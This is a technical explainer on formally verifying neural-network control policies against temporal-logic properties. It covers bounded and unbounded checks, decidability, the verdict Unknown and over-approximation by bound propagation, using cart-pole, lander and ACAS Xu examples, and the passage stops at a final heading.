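# Bounded and unbounded temporal-logic verification of learned policies, and the verdict Unknown

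## What does it mean to verify a learned policy against a temporal-logic property?

Formally verifying a learned policy means trying to prove mathematically that a trained neural network, acting step by step in a model of its environment, meets a stated requirement in every situation the model allows. The network might balance a pole, land a spacecraft or steer an aircraft away from another one. Unlike testing, which counts failures over many runs, verification aims to cover every possible run at once, including those no tester would think to try.

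A requirement must be stated precisely before anyone can prove that a policy meets it, so engineers write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL is closely tied to a technique called model checking. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model checker explores all possible executions of a model and either confirms that every one satisfies the formula or returns one that does not. Learned policies make this harder because their inputs can be real numbers, such as the position of a cart or the angle of a pole, and no program can go through those values one by one.

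### The policy and its environment

A *policy* is a trained network that maps observations to actions. Some policies also have a memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at each step and takes as an extra input at the next. In cart-pole, a standard toy problem, a cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and at each step the policy pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. According to *Cart Pole*, the documentation for Gymnasium's widely used simulator, an episode ends once the pole tilts more than 12 degrees either way or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

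The environment is everything outside the policy. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe it with a transition relation, written τ, that takes the current state and the policy's action and gives the *set* of states that may come next:

xₜ₊₁ ∈ τ(xₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action. The lunar-lander example needs a set of possible next states because wind can make the same engine burn from the same position leave the craft in different places. The set carries no probabilities, so a gust that the model permits counts as much as any other outcome, however rare it is in reality. In a deterministic environment, the set always has exactly one member.

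The policy and environment together form the *closed loop*. The policy takes its memory and an observation of the current state, often a partial one, and produces an action and a new memory. The environment then moves to some member of τ, the policy receives the next observation, and the process repeats. A *path* is an infinite sequence of states that the loop can produce, together with the policy's memory at each step if it has one.

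Even a policy that never acts at random has many paths, because the starting state and the environment's response vary. In Gymnasium's cart-pole, each starting value can be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. Gymnasium stops every episode after 500 steps, but this is a limit of the simulator. The path continues beyond it, and a requirement may also apply to those later steps.

### One decision and the whole run

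Much research on neural-network verification concerns a single decision. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe the problem as checking whether every input in a given set leads to an output in a set of acceptable outputs, and they explicitly exclude closed-loop safety from their survey. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call such checks step-wise and find them the most mature part of the field, largely because a verifier can do them without modelling the environment.

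ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft, clearly shows what a step-wise check misses. Researchers compressed an early version of its very large rule table into 45 small neural networks, which became a popular benchmark. *Reluplex* (2017), which presents a verification algorithm for such networks, includes a property about an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and closing. In that situation the network must not pick "clear of conflict", the advisory to do nothing. This is a sensible requirement, but it covers only one evaluation of one network, not how the aircraft responds to the turn or what the system advises a second later.

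Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the aircraft actually come too close. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, all of which favour the system. They then worked backwards from the unsafe states, using a version of the system that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before the networks run. They replayed the failures they found on the original system, without rounding, and usually found a real near mid-air collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the system ordered a turn that took it back into the intruder's path.

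Simulation would be a poor way to find some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft began with some vertical separation, and found an average of 0.07 unsafe cases per batch.

Learned policies outside aviation have the same problem. A policy's actions determine the states it faces next, and Marzari and colleagues point out that small errors can compound over a long run, so a policy that is robust at every step can still reach an unsafe state.

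### Temporal operators

An LTL formula is built from statements about a single state. In the version Hosseini and colleagues use, these statements are linear inequalities, such as "the tilt is at most 12 degrees". The operators *and*, *or* and *not* combine them, and temporal operators specify when they must hold.

| Operator | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next, ○φ | φ holds one step from now | ○(tilt at most 12°): after the coming push the pole is still within its limit |
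| always, □φ | φ holds now and at every later step | □(tilt at most 12°): the pole never tips past its limit |
| eventually, ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later step | ◇(landed): the craft lands sooner or later |
| until, ψ U φ | φ holds now or at some later step, and ψ holds at every step before that | (upright) U (landed): the craft lands, and stays upright all the way down |

The "until" operator is stricter than the English word because it requires the second event to happen, so a lander that hovers upright forever violates the last formula. A fifth operator, *release*, written ψ R φ, requires φ to hold up to and including the first step at which ψ holds, or forever if ψ never holds.

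Temporal operators can be nested, and their order changes the meaning. "Always eventually over the pad" allows a craft to drift off and return endlessly, while "eventually always over the pad" requires it to arrive and stay.

A *bounded property* is one whose truth depends only on a fixed number of initial steps. For their lander, Hosseini and colleagues check the bounded property that the tilt is below a chosen angle after exactly t steps, which is written as t copies of "next" in front of an inequality. An *unbounded property* concerns all future time. Their cart-pole property is unbounded because it requires that the pole's angle never exceed a chosen limit and that the cart always stay within one unit of the centre. Their pendulum property, that the free end eventually swings up to near the top, is also unbounded.

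### Safety, liveness and counterexamples

Both of those examples are unbounded, but they fail in different ways. A pole that tips too far has failed at a definite moment, while a pendulum that has not yet swung up may only be slow. Leslie Lamport described this distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized it.

A *safety property* forbids some bad thing, and any path that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A *liveness property* requires some good thing, and every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. The continuation can be any sequence of states, so a craft that has hovered for a million steps with an empty tank has still not violated "eventually lands" by this definition, even if the model's physics give it no way to land.

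"Lands within 300 steps" is technically a safety property, even though it describes a goal to reach, because a craft still in the air at step 300 has violated it and nothing it does later can change that. "Until" combines safety and liveness. Staying upright before touchdown is the safety part, and touching down is the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits this way, into a safety property and a liveness property that must both hold.

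A *counterexample* is a path that violates the property. If the property is a safety property, a finite beginning of the path is enough to show the violation. A violation of a liveness property depends on the whole infinite path, so a tool needs a finite way to describe that path.

### Every path, and what "not" means

A system satisfies a property only if every path does, from every permitted starting state and under every permitted response of the environment. A single violating path is enough for the system to fail. If some paths satisfy the property and others violate it, the system satisfies neither the property nor its negation.

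Suppose a lander's model has just two paths. In calm air, the lander descends and lands. If a gust comes at the first step, it drifts sideways and hovers forever. Let φ be "eventually lands", so not-φ is "never lands".

- The system fails φ, because on the gusty path the craft never lands.
- The system also fails not-φ, because on the calm path it does.

On any single path, exactly one of φ and not-φ is true. But a system satisfies neither formula if one of its paths satisfies φ and another satisfies not-φ (Katoen, 2019, *Linear Temporal Logic*). The RWTH Aachen lecture slides *Linear temporal logic* give a three-state example, in which a start state leads either to a state where some fact *a* holds or to one where it does not. That system satisfies neither "eventually *a*" nor its negation.

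"The system fails φ" means that at least one path violates φ, while "the system satisfies not-φ" makes the much stronger claim that every path does. To show that a lander is unreliable, an engineer therefore needs only one path on which it never lands. Confusing the two claims does more harm when the property being refuted is "the craft never lands". Refuting it shows only that the craft lands on some path, so a policy that can land only in calm air would pass the check.

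### Three verdicts on a two-valued fact

Either every path of the closed loop satisfies the property or some path does not. There is no third possibility, and nothing about the fact is vague. A verifier, though, reports what it has managed to prove, and for that three verdicts are necessary:

- **True**: the verifier has proved that all paths satisfy the property.
- **False**: the verifier has proved that a violating path exists.
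- **Unknown**: the verifier has established neither.

Unknown means that the proof attempt did not establish whether the policy satisfies the property. It does not mean that the policy is partly safe, or safe with some intermediate probability. The search may have run out of time, or the method may have used an over-approximation (a simpler set that contains every real behaviour and possibly some unreal ones) that was too coarse to decide the property. A better method, or the same one with more time, might return True or False for the same policy.

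A verification method is *sound for True* if the property holds whenever the method returns True, and *sound for False* if a violating path exists whenever it returns False. A method can be sound for one and not the other. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "Unknown" would be sound for both. A method is *complete* for a class of problems if it always reaches True or False on them. Whether a method can be both sound and complete depends on the class. Hosseini and colleagues prove that their bounded problems are decidable, meaning that some procedure always settles them correctly, and that their unbounded problems in general are not.

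Papers define soundness and completeness differently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses definitions close to those just given. A sound algorithm produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs, and a complete one produces one or the other for any network in finite time. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of networks, applies soundness only to the positive verdict and defines completeness as the ability to certify every valid case.

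Liu and colleagues define "complete" in two ways in the same survey. In the introduction, a complete algorithm reports that a property holds whenever it does. Later, a complete solver must never return "unknown", and its "violated" must always be correct. Their definition of "sound" covers only the verdict "holds". A sound solver can therefore return "violated" for a property that holds, which they note can happen when the solver uses an over-approximation. A reader who assumed that "sound" covered both verdicts would mistake this result for a real violation.

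Hosseini and colleagues depart furthest from the ordinary meaning of "complete". They use it in the ordinary way when they call their exact method for bounded properties "sound and complete", since that method always returns a correct True or False. But they also call their lasso search "complete". A *lasso* is a finite path that returns to an earlier state. If the desired event has not happened anywhere along the path, the system can repeat the loop for ever without it happening, so "eventually" is False. They argue that the search is complete because a real lasso exists whenever it returns False, but this only shows that its False verdicts are sound. The search never returns True, and it returns Unknown when it finds no lasso within its depth limit, so it does not always settle whether the property holds.

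## What does a bounded check establish, and what does an unbounded one add?

Many verifiers of learned policies check a property only for a number of steps fixed in advance. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a verifier for neural controllers, includes a number of steps T in its problem definition and specifies unsafe states only for steps 0 to T. A True from such a verifier is a proof about only the first T steps of every path. What it implies about later steps depends on the property.

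### Bounded operators

A *bounded operator* is a temporal operator with a limit on the number of steps. "Always within k steps" requires φ to hold now and at each of the next k steps, and it abbreviates a finite conjunction:

□≤k φ = φ ∧ ○φ ∧ ○²φ ∧ … ∧ ○ᵏφ

Here ○ⁱφ means that φ holds i steps from now. "Eventually within k steps" has "or" in place of "and":

◇≤k φ = φ ∨ ○φ ∨ ○²φ ∨ … ∨ ○ᵏφ

Bounded until, ψ U≤k φ, is also a finite "or", with one case for each step i from 0 to k. In case i, φ holds at step i and ψ holds at every earlier step. Bounded release is similar, with φ holding up to and including the step at which ψ first holds.

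The published versions of these formulas are worth checking before implementing them. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) starts "safe for k steps" at step 1, which leaves out the starting state. Hosseini and colleagues also start at step 1 when they expand "always" and "eventually" in a proof, although their unbounded operators include step 0. The same proof swaps φ and ψ in bounded release, so a program that followed the printed formula could return True for a property that fails. For example, suppose ψ holds at steps 0 and 1 of a path but φ holds only at step 1. The path violates ψ R φ, which requires φ at step 0, yet it satisfies the printed formula.

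### A cart that drifts

Suppose a cart starts at the centre of its track and drifts 1 mm to the right at every step, and the property requires it to stay within 1 m of the centre. At step 1,000 the cart is exactly at the limit, which the property allows. At step 1,001 it violates the property.

A verifier that checks "always within k steps" therefore returns True for every k up to 1,000 and False for every larger k. The unbounded property is False, but this can't be inferred from the first thousand verdicts because a True verdict doesn't include the shrinking margin.

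*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) defines the time horizon as the number of steps multiplied by the duration of each. With steps of 0.02 seconds, a 20-step check covers 0.4 seconds, during which the drifting cart moves 2 cm. The cart crosses the limit after 20.02 seconds. A full 500-step episode in Gymnasium's simulator would last 10 seconds at that step length and end with the cart only half a metre out, so ordinary simulation would miss the fault too. The bounded lander checks by Hosseini and colleagues stop at step 10, which would be 0.2 seconds at the same step length.

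Sometimes an engineer needs only a bounded property. If a robot arm moves for three seconds and then locks, 150 steps of 0.02 seconds cover its whole task. But for an arm that keeps moving, a proof for 150 steps from the starting states applies to the next 150 only if the arm is back in one of those states by then.

### What finitely many steps can prove or refute

A bounded check can refute "always safe" by finding one path that reaches a bad state, but it cannot prove the property however many safe steps it covers, as the drifting cart shows. For "eventually", if every path reaches the goal within k steps, the unbounded property is True, because later steps cannot undo the success. If some path has not reached the goal by then, the property may still hold, because that path may reach the goal later.

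A finite run can either violate or satisfy an "until" or "release" property. For example, a lander that must stay upright until it lands violates the property if it tips over in flight and satisfies it once it lands upright. While it hovers upright, the property is undecided. The table gives the conditions for all four operators, where φ and ψ are statements about a single state.

| Property | The first k steps prove it if | The first k steps refute it if |
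|---|---|---|
| always, □φ | they cannot | on some path, φ fails |
| eventually, ◇φ | on every path, φ holds at some step | they cannot |
| until, ψ U φ | on every path, φ holds at some step and ψ at every step before it | on some path, ψ and φ both fail at a step, and φ has not held earlier |
| release, ψ R φ | on every path, ψ and φ both hold at some step, and φ at every step before it | on some path, φ fails at a step, and ψ has not held earlier |

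Checking the first k steps cannot by itself establish what happens after step k. Proving that a path has returned to an earlier state, or that no step can leave some safe set, gives the verifier information about those later steps.

Hosseini and colleagues tabulate which verdicts each of their methods can return, and their eight entries for plain step-by-step checking agree with the table above. A tick in their table means the method settles some instances of that form, not all.

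That caution matters even for "eventually". Suppose a cart starts anywhere strictly between 0 and 1 m from the centre and doubles its distance at every step. Every path eventually passes 1 m, so the property is True. But a cart that starts 1 mm out needs 10 steps, and one that starts a millionth of a millimetre out needs 30. No single k is enough for every starting point, so every bounded check of the property fails.

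When temporal operators are nested, a True or False on the bounded formula may not carry over to the unbounded one. Hosseini and colleagues test a group of simulated agents that must cover a set of landmarks, using bounded versions of "always eventually at a landmark" and "eventually always at a landmark". Both operators in each formula have the limit t, which goes up to 9, so no check looks beyond step 18. Neither result carries over to the unbounded formulas, because an agent that reaches a landmark and stays for t steps may leave afterwards, and one that has not settled within the checked steps may settle later.

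### Two witnesses on different paths

Hosseini and colleagues also claim that their lasso search can refute release, but their argument has a gap. To refute ψ R φ, they first look for a lasso on which ψ never holds, then check whether φ fails within some fixed number of steps. They conclude that the system violates ψ R φ if both searches succeed, but the two searches may find different paths.

Consider the property "(touchdown) R (engine on)", which requires the engine to stay on up to and including touchdown. Suppose again that the lander's model has just two paths:

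- In calm air, the craft touches down at step 5 and switches its engine off at step 6.
- After a gust, it hovers forever with the engine on.

Every path satisfies the property, but the lasso search and the bounded check together yield False. The lasso search finds the hovering path, on which the craft never touches down, and the bounded check finds the calm path, on which the engine is off at step 6. The error is concluding from one path without ψ that the system "will never satisfy ψ", which is a claim about every path.

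Requiring a single path on which φ fails before ψ has held fixes the mistake. This is the refuting condition in the table, and it needs no lasso. The corresponding argument for "until" is sound, since one path on which φ never holds violates ψ U φ. The mistake does not affect the paper's reported verdicts, because none of its experiments checks a release property.

### Why the bounded problem is decidable

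A computer can always settle a bounded property if the system is *piecewise-linear*, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", describe the policy, the environment and the starting states. Many trained networks qualify because their neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and returns 0 for all others. The physics of a cart or a pendulum involves sines and cosines, so Hosseini and colleagues replace it with a piecewise-linear approximation, and their guarantee of an answer applies to that approximation.

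The method turns verification into a *mixed-integer linear programme*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Akintunde and colleagues encode a neuron y = ReLU(x), whose input lies between known bounds l and u, with four inequalities and a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·δ,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the inequalities force y = x and require x ≥ 0. When δ = 0, they force y = 0 and require x ≤ 0. Each value of δ therefore reproduces one half of the function exactly.

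To check k steps, the verifier makes a copy of the variables for each step, adds constraints that link each copy to the next, and adds the negation of the property. Any solution to these constraints is a real path that violates the property, so the verdict is False. If no solution exists, the verdict is True. The search must end because there are finitely many ways to set the switches, and each leaves a linear programme that a computer can solve.

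The negation has to cover the whole formula at once. Hosseini and colleagues prove decidability by treating the parts of a formula separately, but verdicts on the parts do not always determine the verdict on the whole. If a lander has landed by step 20 on some paths and is still hovering on all the others, the system fails both "landed by step 20" and "still hovering at step 20", but satisfies the two joined by "or". The theorem still holds, because a solver can look for one path that violates the whole formula.

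A bounded check can be decidable and still take a long time. The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but each additional switch can double the number of switch settings. A policy with 64 ReLUs, checked over 10 steps, has 640 switches and up to 2⁶⁴⁰ settings, before counting any for the environment. Many switches are fixed because the neuron's input can have only one sign. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) relates the complexity of the exact set of reachable states to the number of "unstable" ReLUs, whose input can have either sign. That number depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps.

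Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* how the difficulty of a bounded check rises with the time limit alone. They study whether a ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer, whose output becomes its next input, can reach a given region within T steps. If that region is the set of unsafe states, bounded safety fails exactly when the network can reach it.

- Measured against the number of steps T, the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.
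- Measured against the number of digits in T, it is NEXP-complete, and no method can solve it in polynomial time. Seven digits are enough to write a limit of a million steps, so a short problem statement can demand a very long run.
- With no limit on T, it is undecidable.

Restricting the network to four neurons per layer does not help. They write that the computation needed for certification "scales along depth, or number of steps, and not along width".

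Some bounded properties mix "on every path" with "on some path", which LTL cannot express. An example is "wherever the first 10 steps lead, there is still some path on which the craft lands within 10 more". Akintunde and colleagues write such properties in a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic that can specify "every path" or "some path" at each point. They prove that checking them is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their upper bound is coNEXPTIME, the class in which a computer can confirm a proposed refutation in exponential time. Checking takes this much computation partly because a claim about every path may require a separate copy of the constraints for each possible response of the environment. With three possible gusts per step, 10 steps have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

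### Why the unbounded problem is not

The proof of undecidability uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite program and an unlimited tape. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt. Hosseini and colleagues use earlier results that recurrent networks, which have a memory, can simulate any Turing machine. In their construction, the environment copies the policy's action into the next state, and the property is that one component of the action eventually exceeds a constant. A procedure that could always decide whether this property holds could also decide whether any Turing machine halts, so no such procedure exists.

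It may seem odd that a few neurons can hold an unlimited tape. The trick is to store the tape in the digits of a single number. Bournez and colleagues, following a device from 1991, write the number in base 4 and use the digit 1 for a tape symbol 0 and the digit 3 for a tape symbol 1. The tape "10" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Every tape that begins with 0 then lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and every tape that begins with 1 lies between 0.75 and 1. A ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1, but it can climb in the gap, where no tape lies. For example, the expression

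b = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

gives the first symbol, which is 1 for x = 0.8125. The network can then delete that symbol by computing 4x − (2b + 1), which gives 0.25, the code for the remaining tape "0".

Each deletion multiplies both the number and any error in it by 4, so after 20 deletions an error has grown about a trillionfold. The simulation therefore needs exact arithmetic, and an approximation good enough for k steps needs a precision of about 4⁻ᵏ.

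Researchers have disagreed about whether the result also holds for policies without memory. Akintunde and colleagues sketched a proof that it does, with the tape stored in the state of the environment. In a footnote, Hosseini and colleagues reject the detailed version of that proof because it uses ReLUs to build the floor function, which rounds a number down to a whole number. They point out that the floor function has jumps, which no finite combination of continuous functions can produce.

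They are right about the floor function, but the objection does not invalidate the proof, which needs the correct value only for numbers that encode a tape. The tape has the symbols 0, 1 and 2. If these are decimal digits, moving the decimal point one place to the right gives a number between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. A ReLU network can round all of these down correctly, and its output can rise from one integer to the next in the gaps between these ranges, just as in base 4.

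*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024), published a year before the footnote, gives a separate proof that avoids the issue. The proof simulates a two-counter machine, which is a list of instructions that add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation if their counters have unlimited size. The state consists of the current line number and the two counters. These are all whole numbers, so a continuous function can test for zero. ReLU(1 − c) is 1 if the counter c is 0, and 0 if it is 1 or more. The policy needs no memory of its own, because the environment returns its output as the next observation. A network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights is enough for the simulation, even from a single starting state.

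*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system with a ReLU controller is globally asymptotically stable, even when the system being controlled is linear. Global asymptotic stability roughly means that the system settles back to rest from every starting state.

A safety problem can be undecidable even when every violation can be found. For a class of environments that includes simple models of adaptive cruise control, Schilling and Zimmermann give a search that checks 0 steps, then 1, then 2, and so on. The search finds a bad state after finitely many rounds if one is reachable, and otherwise runs forever. So if "always safe" is False for a system in this class, the search will eventually show it, but any sound method will fail to return True for some systems that are always safe.

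### Why some answers must be Unknown

A verifier for unbounded properties that always halts and is sound for both True and False must answer Unknown on infinitely many problems. If it did so on only finitely many, a programmer could add the correct answers to those problems, and the resulting verifier would settle every case correctly, which is impossible.

A better verifier can decide some problems on which an existing one returns Unknown, but it will still return Unknown on others. A verifier can avoid Unknown entirely only if it runs forever on some inputs, gives some wrong verdicts, or restricts the systems and properties it accepts.

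The proofs use networks designed to imitate computers, so they don't show that any particular trained policy is impossible to verify. Bournez and colleagues say their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. Their construction depends on stretching small differences at every step, and they believe that checks with a time limit become easier if the network can never push two states further apart. A policy that steadily damps disturbances may therefore be much easier to verify than the general result suggests.

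### Does finite precision remove the problem?

The undecidability proofs assume exact numbers of unlimited length or size, but a deployed network stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough to encode 12 base-4 digits of a Turing machine's tape. If the whole closed loop has finitely many states, every path must eventually repeat one, and a computer could in principle decide any LTL property.

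Even with a finite policy, the whole loop can have infinitely many states, because the usual models treat the cart's position as a real number. Rounding the model as well can change the answer. The drifting cart travels without limit in exact arithmetic, but in a simulator that stores its position in metres as a 32-bit floating-point number, it stops at 32,768 m, because adding 1 mm then rounds back to the same value. "Always within 40 km" is therefore False for the exact model and True for the rounded one.

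Even for a truly finite system, someone must know how many steps to check. This is an old question in *bounded model checking*, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes a typical run as starting at bound 0 and raising the bound until it finds a witness, such as a path that violates the property. The method is good for finding bugs because, as Akintunde and colleagues note, they often appear within a limited number of steps. In its basic form, it does not prove that a system is correct.

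A *completeness threshold* would turn a bounded check into a proof for paths of any length. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) defines it as a number k such that, if the property holds on all paths up to length k, it holds on all paths. For the drifting cart, 1,000 is too small and 1,001 is enough, but we would have to know when the cart crosses the limit to know that.

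For a finite system, the structure of the state graph gives a threshold in two common cases, which *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) sets out:

- For "always", it is the *diameter*, the greatest number of steps that the shortest route between any two states can take. If a bad state is reachable at all, a route no longer than this leads to it.
- For "eventually", it is the *recurrence diameter*, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. A path that has avoided the goal for longer than this must contain a loop, and it could go round that loop forever.

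*Constraint LTL Satisfiability Checking without Automata* (2012) reports that a threshold always exists for LTL in bounded model checking. Finding a usable one is harder. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* states that the obvious upper limit on the threshold is exponential in the number of bits that describe a state. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* notes that finding the smallest threshold is in general as hard as the unbounded check.

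For a learned policy, the obvious limit is usually too large to reach by search. A cart-pole model has four state variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed), which take up 128 bits at 32 bits each. A policy with 32 numbers in its memory adds another 1,024 bits. The loop then has up to 2¹¹⁵² states, a number with 347 digits, while the deepest search that Hosseini and colleagues ran for their single-agent tasks went to step 20. The true threshold may be far smaller, and a system's structure sometimes makes it possible to bound it. For the max-plus systems in the 2019 paper, a formula based on the system's matrix gives an upper limit. Training does not generally give a policy such structure. A verifier that stops at step 20 with no violation and no known threshold must still return Unknown for "always safe", even if the number of states is finite.

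## How does an over-approximating verifier reach a verdict?

An over-approximating verifier needs less computation than exact checking. It computes a simple set, such as a box, that is certain to contain every state the closed loop can reach at a given step. It then compares this over-approximation with the states the property allows.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to compute such a box is *interval bound propagation*. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper bound for each input and works through the network layer by layer, computing bounds for each neuron. A neuron in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies ReLU, so two rules are enough:

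- The largest possible weighted sum uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. The smallest possible sum uses the opposite bounds.
- ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the bounds [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, and ReLU(2a − b) lies between 0 and 2. Bounding the whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

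Hosseini and colleagues extend this method to the closed loop, which they call *bound propagation through time*. The algorithm puts a box around the starting states and the policy's initial memory, computes a box that contains every state and memory possible one step later, and repeats from that box. It then checks the property on the final box and returns True or Unknown.

The final check in the published algorithm can wrongly return True. It tests a linear inequality at only two corners of the box, the one with all the lower bounds and the one with all the upper bounds. Suppose the property is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 and both variables lie between 0 and 1. The difference is 0 at both corners, so the algorithm returns True, but it is 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. An implementation should instead use the rule for weighted sums to choose the corner. The mistake does not affect the lander verdicts obtained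 from bounds alone, since those properties restrict only the tilt.

### A network whose output is always zero

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the method with a small recurrent network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can take any values between 0 and 1 at each step, and its output z is also its memory:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z(t) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1)), with z(0) = 0

The property is that z is at most 2. Since x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, y₁ lies between 0 and 1. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so does y₂. Subtracting the intervals puts y₁ − y₂ between −2 and 1, and the verifier adds this range to the previous bounds on z at every step.

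| Step | Bounds before the last ReLU | Bounds on z | Verdict on z ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 1] | [0, 1] | True |
| 2 | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | True |
| 3 | [−2, 3] | [0, 3] | Unknown |

The authors write that the property "is not" satisfied at step 3, but their algorithm returns Unknown there, and they go on to prove that the property holds. The proof has two cases:

- If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁, which is at most 0.
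- If x₂ < x₁, then y₁ = 0 and y₁ − y₂ = −(x₁ + x₂), which is also at most 0.

So y₁ − y₂ is never positive. z starts at 0, so each step applies ReLU to a number that is at most 0, and z stays at 0. The same argument applies at every step, so the property holds for all time.

The separate intervals for y₁ and y₂ are exact, because each neuron can take every value in its range. But they don't capture the dependence between the two neurons, which share the same inputs. The upper bound of 1 for y₁ − y₂ combines y₁ = 1 with y₂ = 0. These values can't occur together, because y₁ is 1 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which makes y₂ equal to 1 as well. The pairs (y₁, y₂) that can occur fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The box formed by the two intervals has twice the area of this triangle, and its worst corner, (1, 0), lies outside the triangle.

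### Why the error grows with the horizon

In this example, the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step while the real value stays at 0. After 100 steps the interval is [0, 100]. Each new box includes the unreachable values from the previous box and adds more.

Errors can also multiply from step to step. Suppose the state is a point in the plane whose coordinates both start between −1 and 1, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. After one step, the real states fill a tilted square. The verifier encloses it in an upright box, which is √2 times as wide as the original square and includes unreachable states in its four corners. The next step rotates those corners too, and the new box must enclose them. After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as the original square, although no real state is ever further than √2 from the origin. If the property requires the first coordinate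 to stay at or below 10, the verifier can prove it up to step 6 but leaves it undecided from step 7.

A simple inequality covers both examples. If wₜ is the error in the bounds at step t, each step multiplies existing errors by at most a, and each step adds a new error of at most e, then

wₜ₊₁ ≤ a·wₜ + e

With no error at the start, this gives wₜ ≤ e(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹). This limit grows in proportion to the number of steps when a = 1, as in the recurrent network, and exponentially when a is greater than 1. When a is less than 1, it never exceeds e/(1 − a), so a closed loop that strongly damps differences can keep the bounds useful over a long run.

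Analysing several steps together avoids some of this error. *Polyhedral Enclosures* distinguishes "concrete" analysis, which computes a new set after every step, from "symbolic" analysis, which represents two or more steps in a single problem. For the rotating point, two steps make a quarter-turn, which maps the original square exactly onto itself, so the error disappears. However, the combined problem gets harder to solve as it covers more steps.

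The tool by Hosseini and colleagues tries bounds first because they are fast, and then uses exact solving. In the lander experiment, bounds alone settled the property for all three tilt limits at steps 1 and 2, for one of the three at step 3, and for none from step 4 to step 10. For the pendulum, bounds alone settled nothing.

### Tighter linear bounds

A verifier can keep more of the connection between neurons by storing each bound as a linear expression in the inputs instead of a single number. A ReLU whose input can have only one sign needs no approximation. For an unstable ReLU, whose input h lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, use the bounds

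αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1, and the verifier can adjust it to get the tightest result. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

In the recurrent example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The input of y₁ lies between −1 and 1, which gives y₁ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Subtracting y₂ gives

y₁ − y₂ ≤ ½ − (3/2)x₁ − ½x₂

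The right-hand side is largest when both inputs are 0, where it equals ½. The upper bound on z therefore rises by ½ per step instead of 1. This is enough to prove the property at steps 3 and 4, but the property remains undecided from step 5 on. Linear bounds recover only part of the connection between y₁ and y₂. When both inputs are 0, the real y₁ is 0, but the straight line that bounds the ReLU from above is at ½.

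The straight line and the ReLU's graph enclose a triangle with area −l·u/2, so a neuron whose input ranges far on both sides of 0 can introduce a large error. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* uses this area to rank the unstable neurons and decide which ones to relax. The user limits how many switches the calculation may contain, and a lower limit makes it faster but less accurate.

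### From a set to a verdict

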